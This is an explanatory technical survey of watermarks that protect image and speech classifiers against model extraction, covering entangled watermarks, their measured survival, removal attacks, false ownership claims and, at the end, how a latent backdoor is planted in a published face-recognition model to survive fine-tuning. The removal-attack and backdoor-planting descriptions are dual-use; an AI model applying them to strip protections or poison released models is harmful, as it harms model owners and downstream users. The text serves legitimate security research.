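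In the OLMo models, shared training texts helped a trait pass from teacher to student more than shared starting weights did. One possible reason is that models trained on the same texts come to represent them in similar ways, whatever weights they start from. A teacher and a student could then share enough features for a trait to pass between them. If so, distilling an untrusted teacher into an independently trained student would give a user some protection, but less than the MNIST result implies.

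## How does an entangled watermark tie itself to the task?

The two-input network lost its watermark because the thief's queries contained no information about the weights that produced the watermark. Jia and colleagues try to prevent this with Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), which trains a classifier to recognise watermarked inputs with the same features it uses for one of its ordinary classes. A thief must reproduce those features to copy the classifier's performance on that class, so the copy should also carry the watermark.

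### Choosing the inputs and placing the trigger

The owner picks a source class and a target class, adds a trigger to images from the source class, and trains the model to give these watermarked images the target class's label. For example, the owner can train a model to label a handwritten 3 as a 5 when the image contains a small white square. The source images may also come from another dataset, such as handwritten digits for a model that classifies clothes.

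A model trained without copying the watermarked one must not make the same mistake. A horizontal bar near the top of a 1 would be a bad trigger if the target class were 7, because many independently trained models would read the result as a 7 and the owner would wrongly accuse their makers of copying. Some resemblance between the classes is still useful. On Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, Jia and colleagues found that watermarks survived copying better when the average images of the two classes were more alike. They found no clear trend of this kind for recordings of spoken words.

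To place the trigger, the method computes how strongly each pixel affects the entanglement loss (defined below), slides a trigger-sized window across the image, and picks the position where the total effect is largest. An optional step then adjusts the watermarked images slightly. Some adjustments make a separate, clean model less confident that the image belongs to the target class, which guards against false accusations. Others make the image easier to entangle. The extraction results below include this step.

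### The soft nearest neighbour loss

To measure how mixed two groups of inputs are, the method uses a formula that Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, adapted from earlier work. For $N$ inputs,

$$\mathrm{SNNL}(X,Y,T)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}} .$$

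Here $x_i$ is the list of activations that input $i$ produces in one layer of the network, and $X$ is the collection of these lists. The label $y_i$ is the group that input $i$ belongs to, and $Y$ is the collection of labels. The squared distance $\|x_i-x_j\|^2$ is small when inputs $i$ and $j$ produce similar activations in that layer. The temperature $T$ is a positive number that sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance.

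The fraction is the probability that a point's neighbour comes from the same group, if the neighbour is chosen at random from all the other points and closer points are more likely to be chosen. The numerator sums over the other points in the same group, and the denominator sums over all the other points. The loss is low when the groups are separate and high when they are mixed.

For EWE, one group is the watermarked inputs and the other is ordinary inputs from the target class. The model should give both groups the class label "5", but they have different group labels in this loss.

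For example, two watermarked points and two target-class points could lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, with $T=4$. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 then have weights of about 0.78, 0.37, 0.11 and 0.02. If the watermarked points are at 0 and 1, a neighbour drawn for the point at 0 according to these weights is also watermarked with probability $0.78/(0.78+0.11+0.02)$, or 86%.

| Arrangement | Watermarked points | Target-class points | Chance of a same-group neighbour (outer points) | Chance of a same-group neighbour (inner points) | Loss |
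|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 86% | 62% | 0.31 |
| Mixed | 0 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 12% | 8% | 2.31 |

The temperature changes these losses without moving any point. At $T=1$ the losses are 0.02 and 8.02. At a very high temperature all three neighbours become equally likely, and both losses approach $\log 3$, or 1.10. A network could therefore appear more entangled because of the temperature alone. Frosst and colleagues avoid this by defining entanglement as the lowest loss at any temperature, which is 0 for the separated points and 1.10 for the mixed ones. They search for that temperature by gradient descent, and Jia and colleagues also tune a temperature for each layer during training.

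### Training on the task and the watermark together

The total loss adds this term to the usual cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}(X,Y)-\kappa\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)},X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\,Y',\,T^{(l)}\big).$$

The sum runs over the network's $L$ layers. $X_w^{(l)}$ and $X_{c_T}^{(l)}$ are the activations in layer $l$ for watermarked and target-class inputs, $Y'$ holds their group labels, and $T^{(l)}$ is that layer's temperature. The minus sign means that training increases the soft nearest neighbour loss, which mixes the two groups. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much mixing matters compared with correct labels.

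Training alternates between $r$ batches of ordinary data, with $\kappa=0$, and one batch that combines watermarked inputs with ordinary target-class inputs, with $\kappa>0$. The ordinary batches train the model only on the task. On the combined batch, the cross-entropy trains the model to give the target label, and the second term mixes the activations of the two groups of inputs.

Both settings trade accuracy for watermark survival. In one set of runs, a $\kappa$ of around 10 left accuracy close to that of an unwatermarked model and gave about 40% watermark success in the copy. Much larger values brought watermark success close to 100%, but accuracy fell sharply. On Fashion MNIST, copying removed the watermark when $r$ was above 3, and accuracy dropped significantly when $r$ was below 1. The setting $r$ determines how often the trigger appears in the victim model's training, and the thief's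 data contain no triggers whatever value the owner chooses.

A classifier can mix groups in its hidden layers and still work. Frosst and colleagues found that this happens to some extent in ordinary training. As a network learned to classify photographs, the classes became more entangled in most layers of its final block, while the block's output layer kept them apart. Rewarding entanglement between classes slightly improved average accuracy on MNIST, from 98.82% to 99.16%.

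EWE requires the model to label a plain 3 as "3" but a 3 with a square as "5". This is harder because the model must also detect the square, which the ordinary task never requires.

### Copies made without triggers

In the main experiment, the thief knows the victim model's architecture and has its training inputs, but not their labels. The thief also knows that the owner uses watermarks, but not which trigger or classes. The victim model labels the inputs, and the thief trains a new network on those labels from random starting weights, with cross-entropy as the only loss. Jia and colleagues ran the same attack on baseline models that had been trained on their watermark without the entangling term.

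Watermark success here is the share of watermarked inputs that the model assigns to the target label, minus the same share for an unwatermarked model. The ± values are the reported spread.

| Task | Victim accuracy: baseline, EWE | Success in victim: baseline, EWE | Success in copy: baseline | Success in copy: EWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03%, 98.91% | 99.98%, 99.90% | 0.31% ± 0.23 | 65.68% ± 10.89 |
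| Fashion MNIST | 90.48%, 90.31% | 98.76%, 87.83% | 8.96% ± 8.28 | 58.10% ± 12.95 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.11%, 97.50% | 98.67%, 96.49% | 3.55% ± 1.89 | 41.65% ± 22.39 |
| Fashion MNIST, residual network | 91.64%, 88.33% | 75.60%, 94.24% | 5.68% ± 11.78 | 24.63% ± 17.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 85.82%, 85.41% | 19.90%, 25.74% | 7.83% ± 14.23 | 18.74% ± 12.30 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 54.11%, 53.85% | 8.37%, 67.87% | 8.31% ± 15.10 | 21.55% ± 9.76 |

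Averaged over the six rows, watermark success in the copy is 38.39% with EWE and 5.77% without it. EWE lowers the victim's accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points.

This is direct evidence that trigger frequency alone doesn't explain survival. The trigger never appears in the thief's data for either kind of victim, and the thief uses the same inputs and training method for both. Component frequency doesn't help explain it either. When the source images come from the task's own data, plain versions of them appear among the thief's inputs, but the victim labels nearly all of them correctly, which teaches the copy the opposite of the watermark. The intended difference between the two victims is the entangling term in their training loss.

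The copy can inherit the watermark only through the labels, because the thief takes nothing else from the victim. On MNIST the two victims are almost equally accurate, so their top choices for the training digits must be nearly identical. Two copies trained on those top choices alone would be very unlikely to differ by 65 points in watermark success rate. The watermark therefore probably passes through the victim's full probabilities, or possibly through the few digits that the victims label differently. Entangled features could plausibly affect those probabilities, but the success rates alone don't show how.

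### Claiming ownership with fewer than 100 queries

Jia and colleagues use a t-test to compare a suspect model with unrelated ones, assuming that an unrelated model gives the target label at the rate of random guessing, or 10% for ten classes. They calculate that 30 queries are enough for 95% confidence when the suspect model's success rate is above 23%. At their lowest success rate, 18.74% on CIFAR-10, the test needs just under 100 queries.

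One hundred queries with watermarked inputs are enough because a model that guesses among ten classes gives the target label to 16 or more of them only about 4% of the time. A copy with a watermark success rate of 18.74% does so about 80% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate for unrelated models. Jia and colleagues often measured rates well below chance, so their assumption was cautious for their own watermarks. However, *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) built EWE watermarks for CIFAR-10 and found that unwatermarked networks gave the target label to 17.5% of the watermarked inputs. Such a model would produce at least 16 matches out of 100 about 70% of the time, so an owner who assumed a 10% rate would usually accuse an innocent developer.

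A safer method is to measure the rate on many independent models. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) did this with 30 unwatermarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. It set the threshold so that an unrelated model would exceed it about 5% of the time. For EWE, the threshold was 5.2% on CIFAR-10, which is below chance, but 16.4% on ImageNet, where random guessing would give 0.1%. A 5% error rate is lenient for an accusation of theft, though an owner can make the test stricter by sending more queries.

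### Weak rows and independent retests

The six rows of the extraction experiment don't support entanglement equally well. On CIFAR-10, neither victim learned its watermark properly, with 19.90% success for the baseline and 25.74% for EWE. Their copies differ by 11 points, less than the spread of either. On CIFAR-100, the baseline victim's watermark success was only 8.37%, and its copy kept nearly all of it. The EWE victim started at 67.87%, and its copy kept less than a third. EWE clearly helped the victim learn a watermark here, but this row can't show that entanglement makes a learned watermark more likely to survive. Leaving out both CIFAR rows makes the contrast stronger, at 47.5% against 4.6%.

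Even in the stronger rows, an owner can't predict how much of the watermark a particular copy will keep. For spoken words, the average is 42 with a spread of 22 points, so some copies probably kept far less than the average.

Residual networks were harder to entangle. These networks add the input of each block of layers directly to its output, and Jia and colleagues argue that this shortcut carries forward the obvious differences between a watermarked image and the target class. Training the model to represent the two similarly can then make it misclassify ordinary images from the source and target classes. The researchers therefore used source images from another dataset for these networks, but accuracy on Fashion MNIST still fell by 3.3 points.

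Average accuracy doesn't show which classes such a loss affects. If it were all in one of the ten classes, the model would misclassify about a third more of that class's images. Lukas and colleagues warn that a model may unlearn a whole class while it learns an EWE watermark. Losing one class on ImageNet lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1%, so an owner who checked only the average could miss it.

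Their independent test nevertheless reproduced the main contrast on larger residual networks. When a thief retrained a network with the same architecture on the victim's outputs, the EWE watermark survived on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A watermark that also adds a fixed pattern to images from one class, but has no entangling loss, survived on neither. EWE survived only on ImageNet when the copy had a different architecture, and on neither dataset when the thief started from a network trained on other images. A copy that starts with different features, or builds them differently, is apparently less likely to inherit the watermark.

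Xiao and colleagues got much higher success on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of residual network that Jia and colleagues had used. Their victim model gave the target label to 99.88% of watermarked inputs, and copies made with two extraction methods gave it to 99.65% and 99.32%. Even after subtracting the 17.5% rate for unwatermarked models, the copies' success rates are more than four times the original result. With a deeper residual network on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the copies gave the target label to about 60% of watermarked inputs, compared with 14% for unwatermarked models. The original CIFAR-10 result therefore seems to be due more to a poorly learned watermark than to a fixed limit of residual networks.

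The same experiments show that a backdoor can sometimes survive without an entangling loss. One that blends a pattern into the whole image appeared on about 40% of triggered inputs in the CIFAR-10 copies, against 1.5% in unwatermarked models, though it never transferred on ImageNette. Xiao and colleagues had planted it in only 0.3% of the training data, and they suggest that rarer backdoors can end up more entangled. If so, ordinary training can produce some entanglement by accident, even without the loss.

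### Did the features really mix?

Jia and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that EWE entangles watermarked inputs with ordinary ones. When they plotted the last hidden layer's activations in two dimensions, the baseline's watermarked digits formed a separate cluster, while EWE's overlapped with the target class. With EWE, the neurons often active for watermarked inputs were also more similar to those often active for ordinary inputs. Increasing $\kappa$ also raised a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

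*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the definition:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}} .$$

In the usual linear version, $K$ is a table of dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs in one set, and $L$ is the same table for a second set of equal size. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, centres both tables, multiplies matching entries and sums the products, up to a constant factor. CKA is therefore high when the inputs in one set resemble each other in the same pattern as the inputs in the other.

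The CKA score is weaker evidence of entanglement than the neuron activations and the overlapping clusters. EWE is meant to make watermarked and ordinary inputs share neurons, and CKA doesn't measure whether they do. Centring removes the average position of each set, so two clusters of the same shape can be far apart and still score 1. The tables contain only dot products within each set, so the score stays the same if one set's activations move to a completely different group of neurons. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) adds that researchers have altered networks' representations to produce chosen CKA scores while hardly changing what the networks do.

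Even these show only half of what the gradient account of transfer requires. In a fully connected layer with weights $W$, the overlap between the gradients for a watermarked input $x_w$ and an ordinary input $x$ is

$$\nabla_W f(x_w)\cdot\nabla_W f(x)=\big(a(x_w)\cdot a(x)\big)\,\big(\delta(x_w)\cdot\delta(x)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations entering the layer, and $\delta$ measures how strongly the network's output $f$ responds to each neuron that the layer feeds. The soft nearest neighbour loss and all the measures above concern activations. If two inputs have nearly the same activations in every layer, their $\delta$ values will usually be similar too, and their gradients will overlap. If the activations mix only partially, the second factor can still be zero or negative, and then training on ordinary inputs won't also train the watermark.

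### Mixing as cause or as correlation

The owner sets $\kappa$, so comparing $\kappa=0$ with $\kappa>0$ is an experiment, and it shows that the entangling loss causes the watermark to survive. It doesn't show that mixing features is why the watermark survives, because the loss also changes the model in other ways.

For instance, the loss might blur the boundary between the source and target classes, so that a copy might give the target label to many source images whether or not they contain the trigger. Subtracting an unwatermarked model's rate wouldn't reveal this, because that rate is not the copy's own FTR. When the source class is an MNIST digit, the copy's accuracy largely rules this out. The copy misclassifies 1.24% of all test digits, so even if every error fell on the source digit, it would misclassify only about an eighth of that digit's images, but it gives the target label to about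 66% of the watermarked ones.

Jia and colleagues also tried reversing the loss. They gave the thief the trigger and had it guess the source and target classes, then train the copy with a negative $\kappa$ to separate the two groups. With the right guess, watermark success fell from 41.62% to 0.08% on MNIST and from 48.81% to 6.34% on Fashion MNIST. With a wrong guess, it fell only to 30.14% and 22.82%. This fits the idea that mixing that particular pair matters. But the thief's training included triggered inputs, so the copy could also have learned directly to treat them differently.

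Xiao and colleagues looked for the link across many backdoors and watermarks. Their entanglement score compares the average activations for watermarked inputs, $\bar a_w$, with those for ordinary inputs, $\bar a_o$, and keeps the lowest result over all layers $l$:

$$\mathrm{RE}=\min_l\left|\frac{\bar a_w^{(l)}\cdot\bar a_o^{(l)}}{\|\bar a_w^{(l)}\|\,\|\bar a_o^{(l)}\|}\right| .$$

They take the minimum because they expect a single layer with unrelated activations to block the transfer. Success in the copy rose with the score, and for backdoors it dropped sharply below 0.3. The shape of the trigger mattered little, and even a plain sticker transferred well when its score was high enough.

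They also prove that a high score guarantees overlapping gradients, but the proof assumes that the $\delta$ factor above is never negative. This holds when an input is paired with itself, but not always for two different inputs.

Xiao and colleagues ran a more informative test with their own watermark, which has no trigger. The owner gives the same label to 150 images from ten classes outside the task, and the thief's queries include no images from those classes. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 victim models with different extra losses and then copied them.

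| Extra loss in the victim's training | Entanglement score | Victim accuracy | Watermarked inputs given the planted label by the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% |
| Direct alignment of average activations | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% |
| Compactness only | 0.04 | 93.40% | 68.67% |
| Direct alignment and compactness | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% |

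The two losses that raise the entanglement score when used alone also raise the watermark's survival, which supports a causal link. The soft nearest neighbour loss does so less effectively and lowers accuracy by over three points. The compactness loss instead keeps the watermarked inputs close together along the directions in which ordinary data vary most, because copying distorts the features mainly along those directions. Training with this loss alone lowered the entanglement score to 0.04, yet the copy kept more of the watermark than with no extra loss, and almost as much as with the soft nearest neighbour loss.

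One explanation is that the score is too crude. It takes the lowest value over all layers, so a single unmixed layer can bring it close to zero even if the others are well mixed. The other explanation is that a watermark can survive for reasons besides entanglement, for instance because its inputs stay together when copying shifts the features. In either case, a low score doesn't mean a copy will lose the watermark.

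## Can an entangled watermark be removed from a stolen copy?

A thief who has extracted a model can keep changing the copy's weights. Jia and colleagues argue that an entangled watermark is safe even then, because the copy uses the same features for watermarked inputs as for ordinary ones. Trying to remove the watermark should therefore also damage the copy's accuracy, leaving the thief with a model worth little.

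Removing an entangled watermark doesn't necessarily reduce a network's accuracy, because accurate networks without the watermark exist. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues measured 93.55% accuracy for unwatermarked networks and 91.98% for networks with EWE, Jia and colleagues' watermark. In practice, it matters whether a thief can remove the watermark for much less than it would cost to train an unwatermarked network from scratch.

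### Pruning and trigger reconstruction

Pruning removes the neurons that ordinary inputs activate least. This can disable a standard backdoor, because some neurons respond mainly to its trigger. When Jia and colleagues pruned extracted copies with entangled watermarks, watermark success fell below 20% only after accuracy had dropped by more than 40 percentage points.

Fine-pruning, which continues training after pruning to recover the lost accuracy, was a better attack. In the thief's best case, it reduced watermark success to around 20% without harming accuracy, which still leaves the owner enough evidence to claim the model. But this test favoured the owner, because the thief retrained the pruned network on data that the victim model had labelled, which repeated part of the extraction. Jia and colleagues point out that such labels carry information about the watermark.

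A thief can try to remove a watermark by reconstructing its trigger and training the copy to ignore it. Neural Cleanse, a standard reconstruction method, looks for the smallest change that pushes inputs from all other classes into a given class. If one class needs an unusually small change, that change may be the trigger. Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly index exceeds 2. On Fashion MNIST, the index averaged 8.84 for a standard watermark and 1.24 for the entangled one. Only the standard watermark had drawn the source and target classes closer together inside the network.

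A thief can also leave the watermark in place and refuse to answer suspicious queries. One outlier detector caught 99.93% of watermarked Fashion MNIST images, but it also rejected enough ordinary images to lower accuracy by 7 points.

These tests used one attack at a time. In a systematic evaluation presented in 2022, Lukas and colleagues found that combinations of attacks removed every watermark they surveyed.

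### Watermarks made from two ordinary classes

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes watermarked inputs by combining ordinary ones. The owner picks two source classes, such as aeroplane and car, and a target class, such as bird. The owner then combines an image from each source class in a fixed, secret way, for example by pasting a cropped car onto the right half of an aeroplane picture, and the model learns to label the result "bird". The watermarked inputs stay within the range of inputs that the task covers because they are made of car and aeroplane features, which a thief's ordinary queries also contain.

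The training loss tries to keep the outputs within the task's usual range too. For a combined image $x_w$ and images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the two source classes, the watermark loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{w}=\beta_1\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_w)\,\|\,f(x_1)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_w)\,\|\,f(x_2)\big)\Big]+\beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} .$$

Here $f$ gives the model's output probabilities, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the target label. The bracketed expression keeps the output for a combined image close to the outputs for both source classes.

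These two aims conflict. Suppose there are three classes, and the model gives an aeroplane picture 98% aeroplane, 1% car and 1% bird, and a car picture 98% car, 1% aeroplane and 1% bird. The output that minimises the bracket is 47.6% aeroplane, 47.6% car and 4.8% bird. The label loss then has to raise "bird" above the other two. An automatic procedure balances the loss terms by adjusting their weights during training.

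A further term trains the model to give other mixtures of the same two classes one of their true labels. This term reduced the share of such mixtures that set off the watermark in the victim model from 51.68% to 5.32%.

The bracket is essential for the watermark to transfer well to a copy. A victim trained without it gave the planted label to 80.80% of watermarked inputs, but its copy did so for only 26.95%. With the bracket, the figures were 100% for the victim and 76.20% for the copy. Cars and aeroplanes are equally common in the task's data in both cases, so their frequency doesn't explain the difference. The weaker watermark in the victim trained without the bracket may explain some of it.

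Another test suggests that the thief's queries needn't include the source classes, apparently because images that activate similar features are enough to transfer the watermark. The thief queried a CIFAR-10 model using only images from CIFAR-100, which has no car or aeroplane class. The copy still gave the planted label to 95.85% of watermarked inputs, compared with 97.93% when the queries came from CIFAR-10.

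### Copies with other architectures

A thief may not know the victim's architecture, so Lv and colleagues tried every pairing of victim and copy among three architectures on CIFAR-10. Each victim gave the planted label to all watermarked inputs, and the table shows how often the copies did.

| Victim's architecture | Copy: VGG-like | Copy: AlexNet | Copy: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like | 76.20% | 71.65% | 75.15% |
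| AlexNet | 58.65% | 69.05% | 60.90% |
| ResNet-18 | 62.95% | 54.95% | 71.05% |

Watermark success averages 72% when the stolen copy and the victim model share an architecture and 64% when they don't, so the features that carry this watermark are evidently not specific to one kind of network. Lv and colleagues report that the watermark doesn't survive when the thief sees only the victim's top choice instead of its probabilities.

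They also claim a large advantage over EWE. With a ResNet-18 victim, their watermark had a 71.05% success rate on a copy with the same architecture, compared with 18.74% for EWE. On a GoogLeNet copy, the rates were 83.54% and 3.37%. However, EWE had reached only 25.74% on the victim itself, as in the original experiment, so the comparison is largely between a well-learned watermark and a poorly learned one.

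As noted earlier, Xiao and colleagues trained EWE to much higher success on CIFAR-10. They also tested MEA-Defender. They used two extraction methods to copy victim models watermarked with each scheme, and the copies had the same architecture as the victims.

| Task and watermark | Accuracy lost by victim | Planted label in unwatermarked models | Planted label in victim | Planted label in the two copies |
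|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EWE | 1.6 points | 17.53% | 99.88% | 99.65%, 99.32% |
| CIFAR-10, MEA-Defender | 7.6 points | 0.96% | 96.50% | 99.20%, 99.14% |
| ImageNette, EWE | 1.7 points | 14.29% | 99.95% | 60.16%, 58.79% |
| ImageNette, MEA-Defender | 13.8 points | 1.73% | 79.54% | 72.81%, 67.70% |

On CIFAR-10 the two watermarks survive extraction equally well. MEA-Defender does better on ImageNette, and unwatermarked models almost never produce its planted label by accident. But few owners would accept a loss of 8 to 14 points of accuracy.

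### Removal after extraction

Lv and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark from their extracted copies. On CIFAR-10, watermark success was still 83.8% after fine-tuning, and 78.6% after pruning heavy enough to reduce accuracy to 63.14%. They fine-tuned on the same images the thief had used to query the victim, presumably labeled with the victim's answers, so the fine-tuning test has the same weakness as the fine-pruning test of EWE.

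Xiao and colleagues designed a new removal attack and gave the thief a small independent set of 2,500 correctly labelled images, equal to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. EWE and MEA-Defender both alter ordinary images and give the results a new label, so the network must have a decision boundary between ordinary images and their altered versions. The attack therefore disturbs the boundaries around ordinary images in general, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. At the same time, it weakens the connection between the output layer and the features below it, and it uses the labelled images to preserve accuracy.

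The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10 copies.

| What the removal method does | EWE copy: accuracy | EWE copy: planted label | MEA-Defender copy: accuracy | MEA-Defender copy: planted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 89.15% | 99.65% | 82.15% | 99.20% |
| Prunes and retrains | 87.75% | 81.67% | 83.05% | 62.10% |
| Reconstructs a trigger and unlearns it | 87.05% | 10.21% | 80.21% | 20.35% |
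| Makes the network forget, then relearn the task | 88.57% | 10.23% | 80.15% | 35.54% |
| Loosens the output layer from the features | 87.25% | 5.31% | 79.79% | 5.20% |
| Disturbs boundaries and loosens the output layer | 88.51% | 5.88% | 81.35% | 4.76% |

The new attack, in the last row, nearly eliminates both watermarks while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The EWE copy then gives the planted label less often than an unwatermarked model does, so the owner has no evidence left. This contradicts the claim that removing the watermark must ruin the copy.

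In Xiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 copies, three of eight earlier removal methods reduced the EWE watermark to between 5% and 10%, one of them with an accuracy loss of only 0.6 points. These results don't support their claim that all eight fail against entangled watermarks. The claim is better supported on ImageNette, where all eight left at least 69% of the EWE watermark in the victim model and the new attack left 10.55%.

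### A class of outside images instead of a trigger

Xiao and colleagues' own trigger-free design, the class-feature watermark, gives one label to at most a few hundred images from several classes outside the task. These images have no unaltered originals with a different label, so the boundary that the new attack exploits doesn't exist. Two additional losses, described in the previous section, align the images with the task's features and keep their representations in the network close together.

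Keeping the watermarked images together gives the owner a second way to recognise the watermark. In one victim model, the removal attack cut the share of watermarked images with the planted label from 100% to 19.60%, but the images still formed a tight cluster, and many had moved together into another class. Xiao and colleagues therefore count two labels as evidence, the planted one and the one the images are most likely to move to, which they can predict from the network's representations. The owner should choose this second label before the test, because picking the most common label afterwards would also raise the score of a model that wasn't copied.

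| Task | Planted label in copy | Planted label after removal | Either label after removal (two extraction methods) | Either label in unwatermarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.20% | 65.60% | 79.33%, 74.67% | 12.00% |
| CIFAR-20 (photographs, 20 classes) | 82.67% | 56.00% | 70.67%, 64.67% | 6.67% |
| ImageNette | 82.67% | 61.33% | 76.67%, 73.33% | 11.35% |
| DBPedia (text) | 93.12% | 73.45% | 88.72%, 80.64% | 15.39% |
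| Speech Commands | 92.35% | 70.12% | 82.12%, 79.35% | 8.66% |

The claimed minimum of 70.15% after extraction and removal is slightly too high, since one copy of the CIFAR-20 model kept 64.67%. If only the planted label is counted, the range is 56% to 73%, which is still far above the rate for unwatermarked models. The two-label count doesn't explain the watermark's advantage over EWE, because EWE copies reach only 22.34% after removal when scored the same way. Nine other removal methods left at least 72% on CIFAR-10 copies by the two-label count. The watermark lowered the victim model's accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on ImageNette.

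The same team designed the attack and the watermark, and the attack targets a weakness that the watermark was built to avoid. The team tried no removal methods designed for a class of outside images. The results show that the watermark withstands existing attacks, but a thief who knows the design might find a better attack.

### False ownership claims

A watermark is useless as evidence if models that weren't stolen can pass the same test. Lv and colleagues tested 200 clean and 200 watermarked models with wrongly mixed images as false watermarks. The success rate always stayed below 30%, so they made 30% the threshold for an accusation. If none of 200 clean models exceeds the threshold, the rate of false accusations is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, provided that those models resemble the ones an owner will test.

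*DeepTracer* (2025), a later watermark against model theft, uses a threshold of 20%. This threshold doesn't carry over to other watermarks: for EWE on CIFAR-10, the average unwatermarked model already reaches 17.53%. Class-feature watermarks risk false claims because an innocent model may put very unfamiliar images into a single class. Xiao and colleagues therefore allow a claim only if the outside images pass a test of similarity to the task's data. In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) report theoretical and experimental evidence that false detection is unlikely for a watermark in the internal representations of large vision models.

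Deliberate false claims of ownership are harder to prevent than accidental ones. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) describes an accuser who never planted anything in the accused model. The accuser submits adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that models misclassify them, and picks ones that also fool models trained by other people. An independent model then gives the answers the accuser claims to have planted. The attack always succeeded against the ownership schemes that fit the paper's general description, including in a test on Amazon's Rekognition image service. Publishing a commitment in advance doesn't prevent the attack, because the accuser can commit to the adversarial examples.

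More recent work finds the same problem in related methods. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates false claims against fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its natural responses without planting anything in it. *SWAP* (2025) describes the same attack for soft prompts, learned inputs that adapt a model to a task.

*Membership is Ownership* (2026) suggests one remedy. For image generators, it requires an owner to show that the suspect model differs from calibrated reference models. A judge could apply this to watermarks by testing the submitted inputs on several independently trained models. Adversarial examples that transfer widely should fool many of those models too, which would expose a false ownership claim.

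A thief may also plant a second watermark in the stolen copy and claim to be its owner. Lv and colleagues tested a case in which the thief planted a watermark in a network before using that network for extraction. The final copy gave the owner's planted label to 74.4% of the owner's inputs and the thief's planted label to 7.4% of the thief's inputs. If both watermarks survive, a trusted timestamp can show which came first.

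### Why surviving extraction doesn't guarantee surviving removal

Xiao and colleagues argue that the overlap between gradients that helps a watermark survive extraction also protects it from removal. The linear approximation used earlier suggests that the protection is only partial. If a thief takes one small training step on an ordinary input $x$, the model's output on a watermarked input $x_w$ changes by

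$$\Delta f(x_w)\approx-\eta\,\ell'(x)\;g(x_w)\cdot g(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and $\ell'(x)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on $x$.

When the gradients are at right angles, training on ordinary inputs neither transfers nor erases the watermark. If the gradients overlap, training on the victim's answers can carry the watermark into the copy. Later fine-tuning on labels that the copy already predicts has little effect, because $\ell'(x)$ is close to zero. But a removal attack can make $\ell'(x)$ large, and the overlap then lets ordinary inputs change the watermark response. Xiao and colleagues' proof concerns the size of the overlap and doesn't show whether a given attack will strengthen or weaken the watermark.

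Their experiments also show that a backdoor can resist many removal methods without being able to survive extraction, which is the opposite of EWE's pattern. The backdoor combines features of two classes but has no entangling loss, and it transferred too poorly to serve as a watermark. In a CIFAR-10 victim model, it stayed above 90% after six of the older removal methods, but a seventh cut it to 3.80%. On ImageNette, three of the seven cut it below 12%.

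Entanglement seems to help against some kinds of removal. Pruning is less effective when the watermark shares neurons with the task, and in the class-feature watermark, aligning the outside images with the task's features helped the planted label withstand the new attack. In EWE and MEA-Defender, though, entanglement let the watermark survive extraction but not a determined removal attempt afterwards. The class-feature watermark largely survived both, but it also uses a compact cluster of images and no altered originals, so its success can't be credited to entanglement alone.

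## How does a latent backdoor pass into a fine-tuned model?

The stolen copies in the last two sections were trained on a victim model's answers. A developer who fine-tunes a published model starts from its weights instead, so the new model inherits any backdoor in the layers the developer leaves unchanged, even if the fine-tuning data contain no triggers.

Fine-tuning can still disable an ordinary backdoor. The developer usually replaces the last layer, which holds the old classes, so the trigger's target class no longer exists. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a "latent backdoor" to avoid this problem. They call the published model the teacher and the fine-tuned one the student, although this student inherits the teacher's layers and doesn't imitate its outputs.

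### A target class that the teacher doesn't have

Suppose a company plans to build a face-recognition system for its staff from a published teacher model that recognises celebrities. An attacker wants the system to mistake other people for one employee, who isn't a celebrity. The attacker has photographs of this employee and can alter the teacher before its release.

The attacker first retrains the teacher on a task that includes the employee as a class. The attacker then chooses an intermediate layer and adjusts the trigger's pattern and the teacher's weights until any image with the trigger produces nearly the same activations in that layer as the employee's photographs. Finally, the attacker puts the original last layer back, so the teacher again recognises only celebrities, and publishes the model with advice on which layers to leave unchanged. This advice doesn't look suspicious, because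 Google's and Facebook's tutorials suggested retraining only the last layer.

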